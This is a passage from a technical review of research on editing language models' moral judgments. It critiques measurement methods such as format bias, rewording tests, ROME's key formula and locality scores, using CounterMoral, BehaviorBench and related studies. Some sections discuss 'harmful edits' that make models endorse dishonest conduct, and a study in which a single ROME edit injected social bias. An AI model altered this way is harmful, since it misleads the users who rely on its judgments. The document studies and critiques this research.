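Huang tested for a bias toward affirming by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varying which label stood for which answer. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative answer, although its d₁ was only −0.08. In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes" always goes with affirming, so a bias toward one can cancel out a bias against the other. A test that only balanced "approve" questions against "oppose" questions would have detected almost no bias in this model.

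These biases have most effect when the model is nearly undecided. Huang models the probability of endorsing an act as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's view of the act is θ, from −1 to 1, and the strength of the bias is m, which counts for the act in one form of the question and against it in the other. The remaining term, s, is small for a model that switches sharply from one verdict to the other. Take m = 0.4 and s = 0.2 as an illustration. An undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the act 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other. At θ = 0.8, the figures are 99.8% and 88%.

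An edit that is just strong enough to flip a verdict leaves the model almost evenly split between the two verdicts, which is when small changes in format matter most. The new verdict may then look much less stable than the old one, even though the edit worked as intended. It would be fairer to compare the new verdict with unedited verdicts of about the same confidence.

One remedy is to have the model write its decision in its own words and have another model classify the answer. When Huang did this, 97.5% of the answers gave a definite course of action, and two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

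A model's moral verdict can depend on whether the prompt asks for one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The usual instructions required models to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to judge. Without any instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from those given with the usual ones, and many answers offered support or practical advice instead of blame. Part of that 55% comes from the difficulty of sorting free text into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed on only 66% of them.

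Smaller format changes also altered verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, changed 22.5%.

### Irrelevant detail

An early method for measuring the effect of rewording is SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy), which Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, applied to 11 models. It has five steps:

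1. A language model writes five paraphrases of a moral question.
2. The model under test answers each one.
3. A language model writes a rule of thumb for each answer, such as "You should keep promises to your friends."
4. A text encoder turns each rule into a list of numbers, and the rules become the points of a graph whose connections record how close they are in meaning.
5. A formula reduces the graph to one score, which is meant to be higher for a more consistent model.

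In the formula, each rule gets a share pᵢ, which is its total similarity to the other rules divided by the sum of these totals for all rules. The entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the score for n rules is 1 − λH / log n, where λ is the average similarity. This seems to be a mistake, because five identical rules should score 1, but they have equal shares and a λ of 1, so H equals log 5 and the score is 0. The formula works as intended if λ is the average distance between rules, so the published figures were probably calculated that way.

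GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best score, 0.681. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made answers to the same repeated question less consistent but hardly affected consistency across paraphrases. A tester therefore can't remove the effect of rewording by turning the randomness off.

Bonagiri and colleagues also found that putting a relevant rule of thumb in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.438 to 0.548. An in-context edit does much the same thing, so it may steady a model's answers merely by giving it a rule to follow. To allow for this, a tester could put the old verdict in the unedited model's prompt and measure how much steadier its answers become.

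SaGE is less suitable for testing edits directly, because it compares meanings rather than verdicts. "Breaking the promise was fine, since someone was hurt" and "Breaking the promise was not fine, even though someone was hurt" give opposite verdicts but share nearly all their content, so an encoder might place them close together.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead counted how many verdicts changed. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the Reddit posts, then compared each new verdict with the most common verdict from three runs on the original. Some alterations were trivial, such as removing a sentence or adding that the weather was warm. Others retold the conflict from another point of view, either in the third person or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's vocabulary.

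| Model | Any disagreement across three identical runs | Verdicts changed by trivial alterations | Verdicts changed by point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

They conclude that trivial alterations change verdicts little more than rerunning the same prompt does. This slightly overstates the models' stability. The first column counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, while the other columns compare one new verdict with the majority. When one of the three runs differs, the other two still match the majority, so a single new run would differ from the majority less often than the first column suggests, perhaps 3% to 5% of the time on average. Trivial details probably change some verdicts, and in GPT-4.1 the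 effect is visible even without this correction.

Point of view has a much larger effect, but it is harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems or how intentional an act looks, and either could matter morally. The first-person version also replaced the forum's usual question with "Am I at fault?", which partly changes the answer format. Some of the 24.3% is surely error, but nobody can say how much.

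Ambiguous cases were the least stable. Across all the alterations to the posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. A single average is therefore a poor baseline for an edit to any particular case. The difference in stability also makes the effects of format hard to compare with those in the table. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured format on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas over half the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. The sample had a larger share of unstable cases, which may partly explain why format seemed to matter so much.

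### Relevant context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately varied the context of 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, a second described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. For every version, they averaged 60 answers across three question formats and both orders of the options, so that answer format would not distort the result. They measured a variation's effect as the probability of breaking the rule in that version minus the probability in the original.

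Nearly all of the 22 models moved toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas moved about as much as lenient ones. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people also moved toward breaking the rule, by 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for stated benefits. For most models, stated benefits had the largest effect.

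The three variations may not all count as relevant context. Replacing a stranger with a relative changes a fact, and many people think we owe more to our families. The other two variations mainly emphasize consequences already in the dilemma. People respond to such emphasis, but that doesn't make it a good reason to change a verdict, and a strict reader could call it irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer note that they did not test plainly irrelevant changes for comparison. Random noise is unlikely to shift nearly every model's verdicts in the same direction, but some of the shift could be a response to extra text of any kind.

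*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradiction rates of up to 78% within a single ethical framework. The study used four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the spirit of each of three frameworks, deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models answered every prompt. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permissible", and checked each pair of answers within a framework for conflicts.

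The 78% is 7 conflicts among 9 pairs, all from one scenario under deontology. Adding up the results for every scenario gives conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or about 18% overall. (The printed averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are somewhat higher than their own entries imply.)

Many of these conflicts may not be faults. In the scenario behind the 78%, someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. One prompt asks whether the lie is right, given the duty to tell the truth, and another asks whether telling her the truth is right, given the duty to protect her from harm. The prompts concern different acts and draw attention to different duties. In one published example, Llama-3.1-8B answered once that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and once that it depends on weighing honesty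 against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as inconsistent because the two conditions do not mean the same thing, but a thoughtful person could easily give both answers.

### Controls for a study of moral edits

The most basic control is to run every test prompt several times on the unedited model too, and to report the results case by case. Repeating the exact edited prompt shows how much of the variation is sampling noise. Testing both models in the same period, with the same version and settings, guards against the kind of drift Himmelreich found. This is easiest with open models that researchers run on their own machines.

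Human readers should confirm that each rewording keeps the relevant facts the same. Third-person retellings should count as a separate test, since they may change more than the words. Questions should come in several formats, including "approve" and "oppose" versions, both orders of the options, neutral labels and free text. Refusals and unclear answers should have their own column in the results.

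A placebo edit would also be useful. The researcher would use the same method to change an unrelated fact, such as the location of a museum, and then check how stable the promise verdict is. If the verdict's agreement across rewordings fell from 80% to 72%, the editing method would be making the model less stable in general, and 72% would be the better baseline for the moral edit.

When the added context is morally relevant, the verdict isn't meant to stay steady, so the test should compare how much the context shifts it before and after the edit. Suppose that mentioning the ambulance lowered the model's probability of "permissible" by 15 percentage points before the edit but makes no difference afterward. The edited model may then score very well on rewordings only because it now labels breaking the promise "permissible" whatever the facts are.

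## Whether an edit survives rewording

The most direct evidence comes from CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies's set of moral edits. They had GPT-4 list 30 broad actions, such as "Stealing from a store", for each of four ethical frameworks. GPT-4 then expanded each action into about ten specific ones, which gave 300 per framework. One edit replaces "accountability" with "self-incrimination" in "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability".

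GPT-4 also wrote 30 test prompts for each entry. Ten reword only the action, as in "Shoplifting from a retail outlet is seen as". Another ten reword only the verb, as in "Stealing from a store is considered". The last ten describe other actions to which the old judgment should still apply, such as "Committing fraud in financial transactions is seen as".

Ripa and Davies made the edits one at a time in GPT-2 XL, using the default settings of EasyEdit, a free software library. The table gives average scores over all 1,200 specific actions. A score of 1.00 means the model always produced the new judgment.

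| Method | Exact prompt (reliability) | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| IKE (in-context editing) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Four of the five methods scored perfectly on the exact prompt, so reliability barely distinguished the methods. The scores were much the same on the 120 broad actions, and no rewording score changed by more than 0.10.

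LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, did best overall, although Ripa and Davies conclude that editing methods generally outperform fine-tuning. The poor result for single-layer fine-tuning is probably due to the default settings. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of the same model on facts, the new answer ranked first for 99.6% of the exact prompts, or 92.3% when they limited how much the weights could change.

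Making many edits at once did little further harm. Ripa and Davies used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, to insert all 300 specific edits for a framework together. Reliability averaged 0.93, and the scores were 0.26 for reworded actions and 0.80 for reworded verbs, almost the same as ROME's with a single edit.

### Why ROME depends on the wording of the action

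ROME's score falls to 0.27 when the action changes but only to 0.79 when the verb changes. The formula for the edit explains much of this difference.

ROME changes one matrix, W, inside a feed-forward module. At each token, W receives a vector k, called the key, and turns it into an output Wk, called the value, which feeds into the rest of the computation. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the action with various short random texts in front of it, read the key at the action's last token each time, and average the results. This average is k\*.
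2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new judgment when it replaces the module's output at that token.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The solution to the third step is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C records how large the components of keys tend to be in ordinary text and how they vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, gives less weight to features that most keys share. The vector Λ is the required change in the value, scaled so that the output for k\* changes by exactly that amount.

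To see what happens to another prompt, multiply the edited matrix by that prompt's key, k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

So the edit makes the same change for every prompt, multiplied by that prompt's share s(k). The share is 1 for k\* itself and 0 for a key orthogonal to k\* after weighting by C⁻¹.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each key has two numbers and each value is a single number, positive for "permissible" and negative for "wrong". Let W = (−1, 0), and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹ divides the first component by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The edited case is breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help an injured stranger. Its key is k\* = (2, 2), its old value is −2, and the editor wants v\* = 3. Then k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = (2 × 2)/4 + 2 × 2 = 5, Λ = 5/5 = 1, and Ŵ = (−1, 0) + (0.5, 2) = (−0.5,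 2).

| Action | Key | Share of the change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the promise, in the edited words | (2, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Failing to turn up for a friend as promised, because someone hurt needed help | (2, 0.25) | 0.3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Stealing a stranger's wallet | (2, −0.5) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The rewording receives 30% of the change but needs more than 40% for its value to become positive, so the model still calls the act wrong. Its key resembles k\* mostly in the first component, which C⁻¹ discounts because it is large in most text. Without that discount, the rewording would receive 56% of the change and the theft 38%. The rewording's value would rise to 0.8, changing its verdict to "permissible", but the theft's would rise to −0.1, almost enough to flip that verdict too. C⁻¹ therefore limits the edit's effect on unrelated verdicts, but also on rewordings.

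Rewording the verb, by contrast, does not change the key at the action's last token. The verb comes after the action, and in models like GPT-2, the state at each token depends only on that token and those before it. The module therefore produces the same edited value when "counts as" replaces "is". The model must still turn that value into a judgment after an unfamiliar verb, which is probably why ROME scored 0.79 on reworded verbs rather than 1.00.

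Rewording the action changes the tokens that the key depends on, even if the last word stays the same. "Filching items from a store" and "Stealing from a store" both end in "store", but the state at "store" also reflects the earlier words.

Ripa and Davies give roughly the same explanation, noting that their reworded actions no longer contain the phrase used for the edit. They also suggest the results could mean that morality is stored more diffusely than facts, but the formula predicts that rewording the subject will cause problems for the edit wherever morality is stored.

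Factual benchmarks can hide this problem. Meng and colleagues' paraphrases keep the subject's name, so an edit about Pierre Curie is tested on another sentence that contains "Pierre Curie". ROME passed 96.4% of these tests on GPT-2 XL, though the model only had to give the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In CounterMoral, the fair comparison is with the tests that reword the verb, because there are many more ways to describe a moral act than to name a subject.

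### Measurements on reworded facts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the share directly in *Keys to Robust Edits*. They took 100 facts, had GPT-4o-mini reword each subject ten times (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), and compared the keys in Llama-2-7B. The share generally fell from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of randomly chosen keys. Putting 512 tokens of irrelevant text before the subject lowered the share less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

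They then edited 400 other facts with ROME. The model ranked the new answer first for every original prompt, but for only 61% to 63% of prompts with a reworded subject. On the reworded prompts, the rate was about 63% for Qwen2-7B and 71% to 72% for Mistral-7B. On a second collection of facts, it was 44% for Llama-2-7B.

Over half the edits survived even though most shares were below 0.4, probably because ROME overshoots. Yan and colleagues found that it writes values much larger than the ones it replaces. In the promise example, a target of 10 instead of 3 would make the total change 12, and a rewording with a share of 0.3 would end at −2 + 3.6 = 1.6, or "permissible". But a larger change also increases the effect of accidental overlaps. If the theft had a share of 0.2, its value would end at 0.4, and the model would approve of stealing wallets. Such overlaps do occur. The key for "Michael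 Jordan" was very close to the key for a passage ending in "Kobe".

Their remedy is a small added network that moves the keys of rewordings toward k\*. With it, ROME's success on reworded subjects rose from 62.6% to 75.5% for new rewordings, and to 88.0% for those used to train the network. Locality fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.6%. Trying this on moral edits would require a good list of rewordings for each act.

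ROME also requires the editor to decide where the subject ends. *Everything is Editable* (2024) compared keys taken from different tokens, using another set of factual questions. When the key came from the last token of the subject, ROME got 77.9% of the original questions and 68.4% of their paraphrases right. When it came from the last token of the whole question, these figures fell to 44.1% and 23.6%. A key from the end of the question depends on every word in the question, so any rewording can shift the key. Moral cases often take several sentences to describe, and it may not be obvious which words are the subject.

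Ripa and Davies also tried ROME on a larger model, Llama-2-7b, using only the 120 broad actions. The score for reworded actions rose from 0.30 in GPT-2 XL to 0.47, while the score for reworded verbs hardly changed (0.83 and 0.81). The gain on reworded actions is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It ranged from 0.27 for deontology to 0.04 for care ethics, and with 30 actions per framework, the care ethics gain could be due to chance. Even in the larger model, ROME did much worse on reworded actions than LoRA, SERAC and IKE did in the smaller one.

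### Why in-context edits show the opposite pattern

IKE scored 0.81 on reworded actions but only 0.57 on reworded verbs. Ripa and Davies loosely attribute this gap to differences in how the methods treat actions and relations. A more specific explanation is that the model partly copies from its prompt.

With IKE, the prompt contains the new statement, "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates self-incrimination". Language models tend to continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the same text. A test prompt that rewords only the action, such as "Owning up to an error demonstrates", still ends in the word that preceded "self-incrimination". The test prompt "Confessing to a mistake reveals" ends in a different word, so the model has to infer that the earlier statement still applies.

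If this is right, IKE's 0.81 overstates how well the model connects the reworded action with the original. One could test this by stating the new judgment with several different verbs, or by asking about unrelated acts with the edited verb. The results on other actions partly fit the copying explanation. In the published sample, those prompts also end in the edited verb, and IKE changed the answers to them more than any other method, although all recorded changes were tiny.

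SERAC uses a scope classifier and a small network that answers in light of the edit, and rewording either part of the sentence could cause errors in either component. It has no key tied to one phrase, and it doesn't give the original model a new statement to copy. Ripa and Davies group SERAC with IKE, but SERAC's scores for actions and verbs differ by only 0.02, and under care ethics it did slightly better on verbs.

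The benchmark always keeps either the action or the verb fixed, but people who ask a moral question in their own words usually change both. The results do not show how well any of the methods would work then. ROME would presumably do no better than it did on reworded actions alone. IKE might score lower than it did on either test, because the prompt would contain neither the edited action nor the edited verb.

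### What the rewording scores measure

A high score means that the new word appeared again, but the model's moral judgment may not have changed. Some CounterMoral edits turn praise into criticism, such as the one that changes the label for paying for an item someone left behind from "generosity" to "interference". Others, like the wildlife conservation edit, only replace one description with another. Confessing to a mistake, for instance, can both show accountability and be self-incriminating. A model could learn to produce "self-incrimination" under every rewording and still answer that people ought to confess.

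The score can also be too low. Suppose that after the edit, the model completes "Owning up to an error demonstrates" with "foolishness". The answer is now more critical of confessing, so the edit has carried over in a sense, but Ripa and Davies would count it as a failure because the word is not "self-incrimination". Asking directly whether the act is right or wrong would avoid both problems.

Some of the rewordings also change the case. One suggested rewording of cheating is "committing academic dishonesty", which contains the judgment that the edit is meant to remove. Another is "bending the rules during an exam", which sounds milder and might not be cheating. The rewordings of "Stealing from a store" include "Snatching products from a boutique" and "Lifting goods from a supermarket". These are arguably analogous cases, so the score for reworded actions mixes generalization to new wording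 with generalization to similar cases. Ripa and Davies suggest using crowdsourcing to check the judgments in the dataset, and it would help to check the rewordings the same way.

If every edit either passed or failed, an average reliability of 0.63 would imply a standard deviation of √(0.63 × 0.37) = 0.48. The reported standard deviation for single-layer fine-tuning is 0.39, so some edits must have scored between 0 and 1. The software probably counted the share of tokens predicted correctly. A judgment such as "self-incrimination" takes several tokens, and the later ones are easy for the model to predict once the scorer has supplied the earlier ones.

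Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show how misleading token-level accuracy can be. They asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 factual questions from a standard editing benchmark, and another model judged that about 33% of its answers agreed with the benchmark. On the other 67%, where Llama 3 evidently did not know the expected answer, it still predicted 37.6% of that answer's tokens correctly, compared with 40.6% on the questions it had answered correctly.

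If CounterMoral used token scoring, some of ROME's 0.27 may have nothing to do with the edit. Single-layer fine-tuning changed the model so little that its 0.16 gives a rough estimate of how much, but running the same prompts on the unedited model would give a better one. It would also account for how unstable moral verdicts are before any edit. Token scoring complicates the comparison with Llama-2-7b too, because the two models split words into tokens differently, which changes how much partial credit is available.

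### Why the locality scores are nearly zero

An edit that made the model answer "self-incrimination" to everything would score perfectly on rewordings. The locality test should catch this. Ripa and Davies began with the usual measure, but it returned identical scores in every comparison. They replaced it with what they call the neighbourhood score, the average, over all the prompts about other actions, of

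|p\_after(y) − p\_before(y)|,

where p\_before(y) and p\_after(y) are the probabilities of a word y before and after the edit. Lower is better. The averages were 0.0000 for SERAC, 0.0004 for ROME, 0.0005 for single-layer fine-tuning, 0.0009 for LoRA and 0.0027 for IKE.

These numbers can look excellent even when an edit changes a probability by a large factor, because the difference between two small probabilities is always small. Suppose someone edits the judgment of neglecting one's duties from "irresponsibility" to "autonomy", then tests the prompt "Missing a deadline demonstrates". The unedited model might give "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.002, since many other words would fit. If the edit cut this tenfold to 0.0002, the score would be 0.0018, which is better than IKE's average. In a sample of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, Meng and colleagues found that the first token of the correct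 answer had an average probability of 27.0%. A tenfold drop from that probability would give a score of 0.243, which is 135 times as high.

The score probably tracks the original judgment, because GPT-4 wrote these prompts to lead to that judgment. If so, the edited model could complete "Missing a deadline demonstrates" with "autonomy" with near certainty, and the score still couldn't exceed 0.002. If the score instead tracks the new judgment, a value near zero shows that this word stayed improbable, but the probabilities of other words could have changed a great deal.

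Another measurement supports the view that the original judgments were improbable before editing. Ripa and Davies subtracted the probability of the new judgment from that of the original in unedited GPT-2 XL. The difference was close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics, small for deontology and largest for utilitarianism. IKE's neighbourhood scores follow the same pattern, at 0.0000 for care ethics, 0.0005 for virtue ethics, 0.0029 for deontology and 0.0074 for utilitarianism. The scores seem to depend on how probable the original judgments were.

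Ripa and Davies take the lack of clearly negative differences as confirmation that their edits never replaced a less common judgment with a more common one. But a difference near zero means that the model hardly preferred the conventional judgment, and many of the edits in care ethics and virtue ethics may therefore not have overturned a settled view.

LoRA's lead is hard to interpret because the locality score is weak. Its scores of 0.86 and 0.93 could mean that the model recognized the reworded actions, or that training had made the new judgment likely after almost any action. Earlier experiments on facts give some reason to suspect the second possibility, since fine-tuning can score very well on paraphrases while changing nearly every other answer.

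In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's whole probability distribution before and after the edit. The simplest such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p\_before(y) × ln(p\_before(y) / p\_after(y)), summed over every possible next token y.

D is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose that, for the missed deadline, the edit lowers "laziness" from 0.50 to 0.10, raises "carelessness" from 0.30 to 0.70 and changes nothing else. The neighbourhood score for "irresponsibility" would be zero, while D would be 0.50 × ln 5 + 0.30 × ln(3/7), or about 0.55. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the pitfalls of editing, describes a side effect of factual editing that a measure like D would also detect. Editing a model to place the Louvre in London may make related words like "Big Ben" more likely in text about the museum.

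The divergence may be too sensitive for moral edits. "Laziness" and "carelessness" are both criticisms, so a shift from one to the other doesn't necessarily mean the model's judgment of missing deadlines has changed. A tester could add up the probabilities of the approving answers and those of the disapproving answers, and compare the two totals before and after the edit. The totals would still change if "autonomy" replaced "irresponsibility", provided the tester had sorted the words correctly.

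### Old models and an unused comparison

Most of the CounterMoral results come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, partly because the experiments had to fit on a single graphics processor. GPT-2 XL predates the routine use of human feedback to shape how models answer moral questions, so its "judgments" are probably closer to common word associations than to the considered answers of a current assistant. Llama-2-7b, from 2023, is also small and old by today's standards. ROME's dependence on the key follows from its formula, so it should persist in newer models, though the keys of two rewordings may well be closer together in those models. There is less reason to expect the ranking of the other methods to stay the same.

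Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their edits covered only brief descriptions of actions, that they measured generalization mainly through simple paraphrases, and that they did not check whether the edited models still wrote fluently. They also call their examination of locality preliminary.

The dataset would support a more demanding test than any Ripa and Davies report. One of the broad actions is "Keeping promises", and the specific actions derived from it include "Keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances". A researcher could edit the model's judgment of the broad action and check whether its judgments of the specific ones also changed. Ripa and Davies edited and scored the two sets separately, so their results do not show whether an edit about promises in general changes the judgment of any particular promise.

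## Whether an edit reaches different cases

Huang and colleagues make the broadest claim about moral edits. Based on their benchmark, BehaviorBench, they claim that changing a single answer can shift a model's answers to many other moral questions. This is puzzling given the CounterMoral results, where ROME edits often failed to carry over even to a rewording of the same act. If an edit to the promise case does not carry over to "failing to turn up for a friend as promised", it is hard to see why it should change answers about theft.

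### What BehaviorBench contains

BehaviorBench has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets, sorted into three tiers of increasing complexity.

| Tier | Intended to test | Sources | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | Noticing what matters morally in everyday situations | Social Chemistry 101 | 100 |
| Moral judgment | Judging fairly clear cases | Five parts of ETHICS, two of Jiminy Cricket, low-ambiguity MoralChoice | 800 |
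| Moral agency | Choosing an action in a dilemma | High-ambiguity MoralChoice | 101 |

ETHICS consists of short scenarios grouped by moral concept, such as justice or virtue. Jiminy Cricket's scenarios come from text-based adventure games. Each MoralChoice scenario offers two actions. In one low-ambiguity example, a student discussing a group project can credit the other members or exaggerate their own contribution. A benevolent edit makes the model choose to credit the others, and a harmful edit makes it choose to exaggerate. The MoralChoice edits target the model's own conduct, while all the other edits target its moral judgments.

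Huang and colleagues mainly compared ROME, in-context editing and masked fine-tuning, which trains the model only on the wanted answer, not on predicting the prompt. They tested nine open-weight models and 20 proprietary ones. They measured success by reliability, which they call efficacy, and plotted it for five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. ROME and masked fine-tuning worked well in both directions, while the results of in-context editing varied.

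The labels in the third tier are open to dispute. In one scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset counts refusing as the good action, but many people would disagree. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models scored lower on this tier than on the first, which they attribute to complex cases being harder. Some of the drop may instead come from defensible answers that don't match the labels.

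### How far one edit is said to spread

To look for wider effects, Huang and colleagues measured the model's moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in a dataset where its answer matches the label, before and after a single edit. Their appendix mentions five repetitions, so each score after editing is probably an average over five copies of the model, each edited once. They do not say whether the edited scenario is among those scored, but this hardly matters because one scenario in 100 can change the accuracy by at most one percentage point.

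In the reported results, single edits shifted moral accuracy on all three tiers. ROME and masked fine-tuning generally had larger effects than in-context editing. Edits to conduct carried over to other cases about as much as edits to verdicts.

This spread is a failure under Huang and colleagues' formal definition of a good edit, which requires perfect locality. Such an edit would suit someone who wanted to change a model's conduct in general, but not someone trying to correct one verdict.

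Moral accuracy also combines cases that an edit should reach with cases that it shouldn't. After a harmful edit to the group project scenario, the model might approve of presenting a colleague's idea as one's own, which would be generalization to an analogous case. If it also approved of shoplifting, that would be a failure of locality. Each answer lowers the accuracy by the same amount, so an edit that carried over well can get the same score as one that spread too far.

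### Three explanations for a wide shift

A drop in accuracy after a harmful edit could have at least three causes:

- **A moral lesson:** the model has learned something general, such as that dishonesty is acceptable.
- **A bias toward one answer word:** the model outputs "acceptable" more often, whatever the question.
- **General damage:** the model has become worse at answering questions of any kind.

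Because Huang and colleagues balanced the labels, we can calculate how each cause would affect accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. If a bias replaces a share b of the answers with one fixed word, regardless of the scenario, accuracy changes from a to (1 − b)a + b/2. The table applies this formula to an invented dataset of 50 wrong acts and 50 acceptable ones, of which the unedited model judges 80% correctly.

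| Effect of the edit | Wrong acts judged correctly | Acceptable acts judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| The model accepts dishonesty (10 of the wrong acts are dishonest, and it used to condemn 8 of them) | 32 | 40 | 72% |
| Half of all answers become "acceptable" | 20 | 45 | 65% |
| All answers become "acceptable" | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| The model guesses | 25 | 25 | 50% |
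| The model reverses all its verdicts | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| The model writes nonsense, which counts as an error | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All three causes can therefore lower the score from 80% to somewhere between 50% and 80%. A score well below 50% is more informative, because a bias toward one word can't produce it as long as the model still tends to rate acceptable acts above wrong ones. Only reversed verdicts or answers the scorer couldn't read would explain it.

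Benevolent edits can also be hard to interpret, because a slight new bias can raise accuracy by offsetting an older one. Always giving one answer can't raise an accuracy that is already above 50%, but a smaller shift can. Suppose a model condemns too readily, condemning 48 of the 50 wrong acts but also 30 of the 50 acceptable ones, so that its accuracy is 68%. If an edit made it slightly more inclined to say "acceptable", it might condemn 44 of the wrong acts and 12 of the acceptable ones. Its accuracy would rise to 82% although it had learned nothing about any particular act.

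Reporting accuracy separately for wrong and acceptable acts would help tell guessing from a word bias, since guessing lowers both figures while a word bias lowers one and raises the other. But even then, a model that had learned "anything goes" would give the same answers as one biased toward the word "acceptable". Neutral answer labels, like those in the experiments on yes-no bias, would tell these two models apart.

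A word bias could also explain why ROME's edits seem to spread more widely here than in CounterMoral. Prompts from the same dataset usually share their instructions and layout, which may give them similar keys. An edit would then strongly affect other prompts in the dataset, even when the acts they describe have nothing in common. If so, putting the same scenarios in a different format should greatly reduce the spread.

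Not all the evidence fits this explanation. Some of the MoralChoice questions are open, for example "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" A model can't answer these with a single word, so it has to describe a different bad action for each scenario. Huang and colleagues also report shifts on open questions, but those results are for proprietary models after in-context edits. Such edits leave the harmful statement in the prompt when the model answers about other scenarios, so the model may simply be following its example.

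To check whether editing damaged the model's general abilities, Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on four standard benchmarks before and after editing. With a harmful ROME edit, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.8% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and from 85.2% to 84.6% on an inference test, rose from 33.0% to 33.5% on NaturalQuestions (factual questions), and stayed at 99.6% on GSM8K (arithmetic problems).

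Two of these benchmarks are weaker evidence than they look. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "True" would score about as well as Llama 3 did. A score of 99.6% on GSM8K is implausibly high for a model of this size, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The inference test is more convincing, because guessing between its two answers would score only 50%. Severe general damage therefore seems unlikely. But the answers in the inference test are "True" and "False", so it would not detect a new bias toward "acceptable".

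Huang and colleagues' project page describes a similar result from an earlier study, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024). After ROME inserted one sentence biased against a gender into Llama 3 8B, the model's bias scores also rose for race, religion and sexual orientation. Here too, the higher scores could reflect a change in how the model answers that type of question rather than a general change in attitude.

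### Whether some moral concepts move more than others

Huang and colleagues also found that edits affected justice and virtue scenarios most, commonsense morality less and deontology least. They tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 100 scenarios for each concept. With that many scenarios, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 7. A gap of less than 14 points between justice and deontology could therefore be due to chance.

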